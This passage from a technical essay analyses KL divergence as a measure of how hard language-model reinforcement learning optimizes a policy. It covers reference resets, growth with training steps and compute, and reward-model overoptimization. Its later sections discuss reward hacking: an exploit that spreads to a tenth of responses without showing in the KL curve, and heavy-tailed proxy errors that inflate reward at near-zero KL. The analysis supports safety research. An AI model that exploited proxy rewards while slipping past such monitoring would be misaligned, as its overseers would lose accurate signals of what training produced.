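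In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) gave correct answers a higher reward when the reasoning was shorter. Such a reward can teach a policy to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalized divergence from a reference that they refreshed regularly. This slowed the change without tying the policy to its starting point. They chose the refresh interval and penalty weight that gave the best accuracy in runs without the incentive for brevity. When they added the incentive, the average response of Qwen2.5 7B on the MATH benchmark shrank from 491 to 385 tokens, while accuracy stayed between 64% and 65%.

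A reference can also move continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses an exponential moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, which follows the policy with a delay, much as the target network does in deep Q-learning. KL from such a reference depends on how quickly the policy has moved recently, so it can fall because training has slowed down.

### KL from which policy?

Three quantities can all appear under the name "KL":

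| KL of the current policy from | Effect of a reference reset | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The initial policy | None | Displacement since reinforcement learning began |
| The latest reference | Drops to zero | Displacement since the last reset |
| The policy before the latest updates | None | Size of the latest updates |

The overoptimization laws use KL from the initial policy, while the usual penalty uses KL from the latest reference. If the software keeps only the latest reference in memory, it also logs KL from that reference. In the two-response example, if the reference were reset at (0.7, 0.3) on the policy's way to (0.9, 0.1), the log would show 0.116 nats instead of the 0.368 nats from the initial policy.

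Some papers use "KL penalty" to mean a penalty on recent updates. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to search code repositories, penalizes KL(previous policy ‖ current policy). This makes training steadier but doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

Even the initial policy can change. *GLM-4.5* alternated reinforcement learning with distillation to train its agents. When a run plateaued, the team trained a better supervised model on the policy's responses instead of the original fine-tuning data, then restarted reinforcement learning from that model. At the start of the second run, KL from its initial policy is zero, although that policy already includes what was learned in the first run. Measuring the total change requires computing KL from the supervised model used to start the first run.

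### Ten resets of 5 nats each

Suppose a run has ten stages, and the policy ends each one at a KL of 5 nats from the reference, which is then reset to the current policy. The logged KL climbs from 0 to 5 ten times. These values alone don't determine how far the final policy is from the initial one, as a simple Gaussian model shows.

Represent each policy by a normal distribution in a space with many dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and let training move only the mean. For a policy with mean a and a reference with mean b, the log ratio at a point y is (|y − b|² − |y − a|²)/2. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this gives

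KL = |a − b|²/2.

A KL of 5 nats therefore means that the mean has moved a distance of √10, or 3.16. The total depends on the directions of the ten moves:

| Directions of the ten moves | Distance from the initial mean | KL from the initial policy | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 31.6 | 500 nats | 22.4 |
| All at right angles to one another | 10 | 50 nats | 7.1 |
| Alternately forward and back | 0 | 0 nats | 0 |

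If c is the average cosine of the angle between two moves, the total is 50 + 450c nats. Even a slight tendency for moves to go in the same direction matters, since c = 0.1 nearly doubles the total from 50 to 95 nats. The uncertainty grows with the number of stages. For 26 equal stages, as in R1-Zero's schedule, moves in the same direction give 26 times as much KL as moves at right angles.

Real runs probably combine these cases. If the reward stays the same, successive stages should move the model in partly the same direction, while random variation between batches adds moves in unrelated directions. A later stage can also partly reverse an earlier one. NVIDIA's third run ended when responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The next two runs penalized responses that failed to stop, which made responses modestly shorter again.

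The last stage of *GLM-5* might also reduce KL from earlier policies, although the model's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. This stage trains the policy to imitate checkpoints from earlier stages, to recover skills that later training had weakened. It replaces the usual reward signal with the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's for each token. This is −k1 with the teacher as the reference, so the stage's only objective is to minimize KL from the teachers.

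In the Gaussian model, the total d (the square root of the KL) is at most the sum of the d values of the stages, but this bound doesn't hold for language models in general. Suppose the initial policy shows some behavior once in 10 billion responses. A first stage raises its probability to 1%, and a second raises it to 50%. The two stages have KLs of 0.17 and 1.61 nats. In the Gaussian model, the total could be at most (0.42 + 1.27)² = 2.8 nats, but the true KL from the initial policy is 10.8 nats. Resetting the reference after the first stage hides most of this change because the behavior is no longer rare under the new reference.

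### When every stage has the same reward

The Gaussian model does not specify the direction of each stage. If the reward and the penalty weight β stay the same and every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after i stages is the optimal policy of a single stage with weight β/i.

The proof starts from the optimal policy for one stage, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier. The objective is

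Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ).

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every response. The derivative is r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π₁(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The second stage has the same objective, with π₁ as its reference. Its optimum is therefore

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β ).

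Each further stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after i stages the exponent is i·r/β, the same as for one stage with weight β/i. If the stages have different weights, the reciprocals of the weights add up, so stages with weights of 0.1 and 0.05 are equivalent to one stage with a weight of 1/30.

In the two-response example with β = 0.1, response A scores 0.22 points more than B, and one stage changes the odds of A over B from 1:1 to 9:1. A second stage multiplies the odds by nine, to 81:1, which gives A a probability of 98.8%. KL from the initial policy is now 0.627 nats, but KL from the latest reference is only 0.066 nats, because the second stage had little probability left to move from B to A.

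Normally distributed rewards don't run out in this way. Each stage moves the reward distribution by σ²/β in the same direction, so the d values add exactly, and ten stages of 5 nats produce the full 500 nats. The mean reward would then be 31.6 standard deviations above its starting value. Rewards on a real task are unlikely to stay normal that far out, so a run of equal stages with the same reward probably includes a lot of movement that doesn't raise the reward.

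Repeated resets weaken the penalty's effect on the final policy. As the number of stages i grows, β/i approaches zero, and the optimum approaches that of training without a penalty. The penalty still limits the change within each stage, so it mainly affects how quickly the policy approaches that optimum.

In practice, stages rarely reach their optimum. Raising the probability of success from one in a thousand to certainty requires at least 6.9 nats of KL. With DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, the penalty for this is at least 0.007 points of reward and the gain is almost a full point, so the change would already be worthwhile in the first stage, without a reset. Resets matter more if the policy has also accumulated a lot of KL that doesn't help the reward. At a total of 500 nats, the same weight deducts half a point, and a reset removes the deduction. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within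 each group, which changes the scale of the reward as the policy improves, so the β/i rule holds only approximately.

### When every stage has a new reward model

The iterated training that Gao and colleagues analyzed also consists of stages, but it replaces the reward model instead of the reference policy. They predicted a gain of β·d·ln k, where β is the law's constant, not the penalty weight. The prediction assumes that d adds up across stages, which they based on how KL grew in their runs.

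If α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the gold reward with a single reward model peaks at 7.4, when d is 7.4 (a KL of about 55 nats). It falls to −2.4 by 500 nats, the KL after ten stages in the same direction. With a fresh reward model in every stage, the law predicts a gold reward of 49.1 at the same distance. This is because each new reward model is trained on text from the current policy, so the policy starts every stage within that model's training distribution.

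A reference reset has no such effect, because the reward model is still as unreliable on the policy's current text as before. Applying the law afresh after each reset, with KL measured from the latest reference, would wrongly predict a gold reward of 49.1 in this example instead of −2.4. For the law, KL should be measured from the policy whose text trained the reward model.

Assuming that d adds up across stages is less natural when each stage uses a new reward model than when the reward stays the same. Suppose that half of each stage's 5 nats comes from movement in a direction on which all the reward models agree, and half from errors specific to that stage's model. In the Gaussian model, the shared movements add up to 250 nats over ten stages. If the errors are unrelated, the movements they cause are at right angles to each other and add up to only 25 nats. The total is then 275 nats, which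 gives a d of 16.6 instead of 22.4, and errors account for 9% of the KL. With one reward model throughout, the errors would all be in the same direction and account for half of the 500 nats.

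## How KL relates to training steps and compute

In the runs that Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. After the same number of steps, the policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than the one with 1.2 billion. Since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, the larger policy would have needed more steps to reach its peak.

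### Directed movement and random walks

The Gaussian model used above for resets also applies to individual training steps. If all steps are the same size and go in the same direction, KL is proportional to t², where t is the number of steps. If they go in random directions, they are at right angles on average, so KL is proportional to t. If KL is 10 nats at step 100, it reaches 1,000 nats at step 1,000 in the first case and 100 nats in the second.

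A policy that moves steadily in one direction reaches a KL of 10 nats from the initial policy in 100 steps with 0.001 nats between successive policies, while a random walk needs 0.1 nats per step. A team that logs KL from both the previous policy and the initial policy can therefore estimate how consistently its policy is moving in one direction.

Real training mixes the two. If each step has a KL of k and the average cosine of the angle between two steps is c, the total after t steps is

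KL = k·t + k·c·t·(t − 1).

With c = 0.01, any two steps look almost unrelated, but the second term overtakes the first after about 100 steps and makes up 91% of the total after 1,000. KL therefore grows nearly linearly at first and quadratically later. If each step resembles only the steps shortly before and after it, for instance because the training data keep changing, growth starts out nearly quadratic and becomes linear. Extrapolating from the first hundred steps can therefore give a KL that is much too low in the first case and much too high in the second.

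### Evidence for steady movement

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights themselves move steadily, by fitting a straight line to each weight against the step number across checkpoints from a mathematics run. For more than 70% of the weights, the line explained over 70% of the variance (R² > 0.7), and R² was typically near 0.8. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms.

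A straight line fitted to a pure random walk has an R² of about 0.44 on average, so a high R² is weaker evidence of a linear trend than it looks. The values for reinforcement learning were well above 0.44, but those for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model centered on about 0.4, no higher than a random walk would give.

Extrapolation is a harder test, since the past direction of a random walk does not help predict its future. Wang and colleagues extended the line from the initial weights through those at step 300, without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved until the line reached roughly the position for step 900, then declined. So the direction was informative up to about three times the distance between the initial weights and those at step 300.

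The proposed explanation is that the training signal is very noisy. A correct answer rewards every token in the response, including the bad ones, so rare patterns get lost in the noise and only frequent ones add up over many steps. As a test, adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² of the weights from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with plain gradient descent did not remove the linearity in reinforcement learning, so momentum in the optimizer is not the cause.

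In the same study, the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of base-model responses also changed almost linearly with t. Since k2 approximates KL for small changes, log ratios that grow in proportion to t imply a KL that grows with t², as in the runs of Gao and colleagues. This inference is indirect because KL averages over the policy's responses, not the base model's.

Researchers disagree about how straight the path is. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduces the weight changes to a single dominant direction and extrapolates linearly along it. It also cites a competing method, NExt, which trains a separate predictor for movement along this direction on the grounds that the movement need not be linear.

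### What slows the growth

KL cannot grow quadratically forever. A KL penalty is the most direct way to stop this growth, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL leveled off when the penalty was strong enough. Without a penalty, several other factors can slow the growth.

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and many teams reduce it during a run. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the total distance is proportional to the sum of the learning rates. A cosine schedule that falls to zero halves this sum compared with a constant rate, so the final KL, which scales with the square of the distance, is a quarter as large. If the policy follows a random walk, the KL is proportional to the sum of the squared rates, and the same schedule reduces it to three eighths of its constant-rate value.

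The gradient also shrinks as the policy approaches a perfect score. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient for a pass/fail reward as

J · (1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻),

where J is the pass rate on a prompt, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the average gradients of the log-probability over passing and failing responses. The factor J(1 − J) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces the factor with its square root and makes the drop fivefold instead of 25-fold. But at a pass rate of 99%, all 16 responses in a group pass about 85% of the time, and such a group contributes no gradient.

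The policy can still take sizable steps when the gradient is weak and noisy, because Adam-type optimizers rescale the gradient by its recent size. Its movement may then become more random, with KL growing linearly while the reward barely changes. Teams remove prompts the policy has mastered, which keeps the useful gradient larger.

Even if the policy keeps moving at the same rate, KL has a ceiling. KL equals the average of ln(1/ρ(y)) over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. Because entropy cannot be negative, KL cannot exceed that average, which measures how improbable the policy's responses were under the initial policy. To see the effect in the two-response example, suppose training raises the log-odds of A over B at a constant speed, so that A goes from 50% to 60% in the first 100 steps.

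| Step | Probability of A | KL (nats) | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| 400 | 84% | 0.245 | 0.322 |
| 800 | 96% | 0.533 | 1.29 |
| 1,600 | 99.8% | 0.682 | 5.16 |

The limit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For long responses, the limit is far higher. If the initial policy gives the tokens of a final response a typical probability of 61%, or 0.5 nats each, the limit over 20,000 tokens is 10,000 nats. If KL were 10 nats at step 100 and grew quadratically, it would reach this limit at about step 3,200. At step 10,400, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, it would be 108,000 nats. The initial policy would then have to give the typical token a probability below 0.5%, which is implausible for readable reasoning. In a run of that length, KL must therefore either be much lower at step 100 or stop growing quadratically.

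The KL from choosing a strategy has a much lower maximum than the KL of the full text. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In its theory, reinforcement learning with a vanishingly small KL penalty ends at the initial policy restricted to the strategies that the training problems favor. If these strategies had a combined probability of 5% at the start, the KL from choosing a strategy ends at ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

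Their experiments partly resemble this. On 240 questions, Qwen3-14B used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 responses to the same question. Such strategies may have been very rare at the start, but even raising a strategy's probability from one in a million to certainty adds at most 13.8 nats of KL.

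### Small steps do not bound the total

Several papers show that one update changes the policy only a little. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat an update as an attempt to fit the policy to an improved target, the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They prove that for a sufficiently small update, the new policy's KL from the old one is at most about the target's.

For runs without a KL penalty, another bound comes from clipping, which PPO and related algorithms use to discourage large changes in a token's probability. If clipping keeps the ratio of new to old probability between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, no token can contribute more than ln(1/(1 − ε)) to the KL. With ε = 0.2, this is 0.223 nats per token, or about 4,500 nats over 20,000 tokens. For small steps, the bound becomes proportional to ε², but even ε²/2 per token allows 400 nats over the same 20,000 tokens in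 a single update. Clipping also does not strictly enforce the range, because it only removes the gradient that would push a token's ratio further out, and updates meant for other tokens can still move the ratio outside the range.

Actual steps are far smaller than these limits allow. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated the KL between the policies before and after each update while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The KL multiplied by their regularization weight β never exceeded 0.004. They attribute the small values to small learning rates and limits on gradient size.

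Even with a tight KL limit on each step, the policy can end up far from its starting point. If each of 1,000 steps has a KL of 0.001 nats, the per-step KLs sum to 1 nat. But in the Gaussian model, if those steps all move the policy in the same direction, its KL from the starting point is 1,000 nats. Outside the Gaussian model, that KL can be even larger, as in the earlier example of a rare behavior that training made common in two stages.

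Zhu and colleagues also measured KL in a DAPO run without a KL penalty. The average KL per token from the base model rose steadily throughout, which they present as evidence that clipping keeps KL under control. The rise was gradual, but it gives no sign of an upper limit. Most of their own training runs lasted 150 to 500 steps, which is short compared with the largest published runs.

In another experiment, they trained only some of the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they trained only the principal weights, the half that matters most in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix, KL rose slowly. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 53.8% after 320 steps, compared with 57.4% for full training. When they instead trained the non-principal and the smallest weights, about 74% of the total, KL closely followed that of the full run and accuracy reached 56.2%. So the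 same number of steps with the same data and algorithm can produce different KLs, depending on which weights are trained.

### Recent measurements of KL against steps

Few published measurements track KL from the initial policy through a run of thousands of steps. Most KL measurements from 2026 come from small models and short runs, and many are reported without specifying whether they are summed over a response or averaged over tokens. They still show that the number of steps is a poor substitute for KL.

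*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports runs on looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, KL grew from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003, and the model did not improve. In four other runs, which used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and lasted between 94 and 421 steps, KL stayed near 0.0002. Yet Zhu and colleagues saw KL rise steadily at the same learning rate on other models, so the learning rate alone does not determine KL either.

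The choice of optimizer also affects how much KL a run produces. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) measures KL from the initial policy on 1,000 held-out mathematics prompts, with four responses each. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW produced more KL than Muon at the same learning rate. Muon produced more for two Qwen3 models, but there each optimizer used the learning rate that worked best for it, which may explain the reversal.

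The initial policy also affects KL. In *ProFit* (2026), reinforcement learning from a base model ended at a KL of about 0.17, while two runs that started after supervised fine-tuning stayed below 0.05. *ProFit* interprets the lower values as safer training. But if each run used its own starting model as the reference, the lower values exclude any changes from the fine-tuning. Responses in one of the fine-tuned runs also grew from about 1,400 to more than 8,000 tokens. If the logged values are token averages, even a KL of 0.05 would amount to about 400 nats over an 8,000-token response.

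A model may still be changing when its KL curve is flat. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) compares the KL over responses with a KL over prompts, which tracks the probability the model assigns to the text of the questions. With a fixed limit on the response KL, the response KL stayed nearly flat while the prompt KL kept rising. The overoptimization laws don't account for changes in the prompt KL because they take the prompt as given.

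### The compute cost of a nat

For best-of-n, the KL is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so reaching a given KL takes about e^(KL+1) draws. Ten nats takes about 60,000 draws, and 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion. Each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, and each new answer requires the full number again.

Reinforcement learning uses compute to increase KL once, during training, and each additional nat can take fewer steps as the run goes on. If KL grows quadratically with steps and reaches 10 nats at step 100, the next 10 nats take about 41 steps, and going from 990 to 1,000 nats takes about five. If the policy moves in a random walk instead, KL grows linearly, so every 10 nats take 100 steps.

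The compute used per step also varies with the model's size, the number of responses and their length. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses of 500 tokens at each step generates 128 million tokens. Another run of 1,000 steps, with 8,192 responses of 10,000 tokens at each step, generates 82 billion. If both runs end at a KL of 100 nats, the second has used 640 times as many tokens per nat.

In the Gaussian model with plain gradient descent, doubling the number of independent responses in a batch halves the random part of each step's KL and leaves the directed part unchanged. Larger batches therefore produce less KL for the same compute, but a greater share of it comes from movement that raises the reward.

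Published runs differ widely in GPU-hours per step:

| Run | GPU-hours | Steps | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 100,000 (GB200) | 7,400 | 13.5 |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 50,000 (GB200) | 7,100 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | 10,400 | 9.6 |
| 50-million-parameter model | 160 (H200) | 2,000 | 0.08 |

The GPU-hours in the first three rows are from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ScaleRL recipe. The last row is from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which counts compute in floating-point operations because equal numbers of operations can take different amounts of time on the same hardware.

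Straight-line extrapolation can change a policy, and therefore its KL, with almost no compute and no generated responses. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 ordinary training steps with 100 extrapolated steps. After 180 ordinary steps, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024, a score that standard training took 1,100 steps to reach.

### Reward as a function of compute

Since compute has no fixed exchange rate with KL, studies of large runs have fitted the reward directly to compute. Khatri and colleagues use the formula

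R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent and R₀ the initial pass rate. A is the pass rate that the run approaches in the limit. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply it rises. With B = 2, a run has made 90% of the gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, sampling 16 responses to each. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The researchers left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits, where the curve was less regular.

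Compute is also an imperfect measure of optimization, because the reward curve depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the curve's asymptote, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but also raised A. Longer responses tend to raise sequence KL too, so changing the length limit affects compute, KL and reward together.

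Two 2026 studies of language models also consider a simpler form, in which the reward rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits this log-linear law to small models and finds that the loss at the end of pretraining strongly predicts the reward after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues derive both the log-linear and the sigmoid form as local approximations to their model of strategy selection. They trained Qwen3-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model for 200 steps with 8,192 responses per step, and found that the predictions were more reliable for some training data and types of test than for others.

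A log-linear law resembles the middle of the sigmoid and can hold only over a limited range, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. With B = 2, the straight line through the midpoint would cover the entire gain in less than a tenfold increase in compute, so a log-linear law that holds over a wider range implies a gentler curve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language models, found that the best performance for a given amount of compute in the game environment Craftax did not follow one log-linear law throughout training. It argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

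These formulas cannot describe overoptimization, because they only rise or level off. They also predict the proxy reward, not the gold reward. Khatri and colleagues saw a hint of the difference between the two in runs with small batches, where performance on separate benchmarks stagnated early while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept improving.

Together, the sigmoid and steady movement suggest that much of a long run's KL comes after most of its reward. Suppose B is 2 and every step uses the same compute. Between three and ten times C_mid, the run gains only another 9% of its total reward improvement, but KL grows elevenfold. If the policy moved in a random walk instead, KL would still more than triple.

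### Putting a large run on a KL axis

Khatri and colleagues trained without a KL term in the loss, but a team can still compute the KL curve of such a run from its saved checkpoints. The held-out responses from each evaluation could serve as samples if the team saves them with the policy's log-probabilities.

Scoring the held-out responses with the initial policy would take little compute. Generating or scoring a token takes about 2 floating-point operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, 100 steps use 76,800 responses, so scoring one response to each of the 1,000 held-out problems would add about 0.3% to the compute for those steps, if lengths are similar. At a KL of 100 nats, the sampling error in the estimate would be about 0.4 nats, or somewhat more if KL varies strongly between problems.

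Shah and colleagues similarly measured sequence KL between the reference and the policy on mathematics and biology questions, at checkpoints of a short run. KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, but they could not use this to explain the difference in performance.

For a long run, a useful log would contain:

- the sum of the log ratios for each response, together with its length in tokens
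- the number of updates and the total compute at each checkpoint
- the KL between successive policies, to separate directed movement from a random walk
- the sampling settings and the identity of the initial policy

Training samples are less suitable for estimating KL. In ScaleRL, the generating machines receive new weights partway through a response, so several successive policies may have generated parts of it. The recipe also cuts off overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence that tells the model to stop and answer. The policy did not generate those tokens, so the KL calculation has to exclude them, as it does text from tools.

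## Whether equal KL means equal optimization

Two policies may not have been optimized equally hard even if both are known to be exactly 20 nats of sequence KL from the initial policy. "Optimized" could mean how much proxy reward a policy has gained or how far it has moved along the rise and fall of the gold reward. KL tracks both imperfectly, and Gao and colleagues themselves warned against using it to compare different methods.

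### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to bring it down again. They attribute the difference to best-of-n searching close to the initial policy, while reinforcement learning builds each step on the last.

Best-of-n achieves close to the highest reward possible for its KL. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL of 5.9 nats. The σ√(2·KL) bound limits the average to 3.44 standard deviations at that KL. By the same bound, a trained policy needs just over 5 nats to average 3.24. If its KL is 60 nats, more than 90% of that was unnecessary for the reward.

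Gao and colleagues give two general reasons why equal KL may not mean equal optimization. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. A very small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior substantially at a low KL.

A reasoning model with responses of 20,000 tokens illustrates both. In one run, training raises the frequency of an exploit from one in 1,000 responses to every response, which can take as little as 6.9 nats. In another, the wording drifts by 0.001 nats per token, or 20 nats per response, and neither reward changes. The values of d are 2.6 and 4.5, so the harmless policy appears more heavily optimized on the axis used by the overoptimization laws.

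An exploit that is still spreading is even harder to notice. Raising its rate from 0.1% to 10% of responses takes only 0.37 nats. If the policy has already drifted by 20 nats, a KL estimate from 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.4 nats, so the exploit could reach a tenth of all responses without a visible change in the KL curve.

Despite these problems, Gao and colleagues defend KL as a measure within one method, where it gave consistent trends across proxy and policy sizes. This would make sense if the wasted share of a method's KL stays similar. For example, if the total KL is always ten times what the reward requires, d is always √10 times as large, and both laws keep their form with different constants. In long runs, the wasted share may change as response lengths, learning rates and training data change.

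"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests proxy reward as an alternative to KL for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since both methods optimize it directly. Their gold scores look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reaches a higher gold peak. Proxy reward also has practical drawbacks, because its scale differs between reward models and because a pass rate used as the reward barely moves near 100%, even if the policy is still changing.

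### The effect of a KL penalty on the curve

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the gold reward was the same. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

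A penalty discourages movement that doesn't raise the proxy reward, so it makes sense that the proxy reward rose more per nat. But the gold reward at a given KL was no higher. In this experiment, KL therefore predicted the gold reward better than the proxy reward did. Two policies with the same proxy reward but different penalties would have had different KLs, and so different gold rewards. In the comparison with best-of-n, the proxy reward was the better predictor.

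### Heavy-tailed errors

KL can fail much worse if the proxy reward occasionally has enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the proxy reward can then grow without limit while KL shrinks to zero and the gold reward does not improve.

They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed. A power law, in which the probability falls in proportion to 1/x³, for example, is heavy-tailed. If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the initial policy, one can construct a new policy as follows:

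1. Choose a high threshold t. Let q be the probability that a response from the initial policy scores above t.
2. Raise this probability from q to c/t, where c is any fixed number. Scale up all responses above the threshold equally, and scale down the rest equally.
3. A share c/t of the responses now scores above t, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about (c/t) × t = c.
4. The KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases.

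The table compares a power law, q = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, q = e⁻ᵗ, for c = 10. In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points for the power law and about 10 for the exponential.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the power law (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

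With the power law, the same gain in proxy reward requires less and less KL, and a larger c makes the gain as large as one likes. But if the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy at a very small KL can change the average gold reward only slightly. The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can scale each response's probability by a factor that depends only on that response's reward.

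The problem is not specific to KL. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have a much heavier tail, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. The KL is ln(1/q), where q is the fraction of responses kept, so it grows without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high proxy reward can therefore accompany an unchanged gold reward at almost any KL.

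With light tails the outlook is better, but only under a further condition. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail even for errors that average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except where the gold reward lies between −1 and 1. In that range it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so their average gold reward approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the range need smaller errors to pass the threshold and end up dominating.)

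Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, while its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. In a separate search for unusually high-scoring strings, the best one they found was very improbable under the chat model. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a small KL divergence can produce a large increase in reward.

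They suspect that the errors in the experiments of Gao and colleagues depended on the gold reward, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause overoptimization. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist at low KL, not that training will find them. It also does not apply to bounded rewards such as pass/fail, where the gain in reward approaches zero as KL does.

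### Chi-squared divergence

The construction above exploits the logarithm in KL, which grows slowly even when a response becomes millions of times more probable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/ρ(y) − 1.

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable enters the χ² average as 1,000 but the KL average as only 6.9.

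| Change to the policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Two-response example, from 50–50 to 90–10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Exploit rises from 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| Exploit rises from 0.1% to 100% | 6.9 | 999 |
| Power-law construction with t = 10,000 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless drift of 0.001 nats per token over 20,000 tokens | 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The first two changes have the same KL, but χ² is 15 times as large for the exploit. χ² is also very large for the heavy-tailed construction, even though its KL is very small.

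Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee based on r, the correlation between proxy and gold reward over the initial policy's responses. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in gold reward, each in standard deviations under the initial policy. Then

G ≥ ( P − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ) / r.

The proof for single responses starts by writing the standardized proxy as r times the standardized gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the gold reward. The gains add up in the same way, so P = r·G + √(1 − r²)·E, where E is the policy's gain in the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no quantity with a standard deviation of 1 can gain more than √χ². Replacing E with √χ² and solving for G gives the bound.

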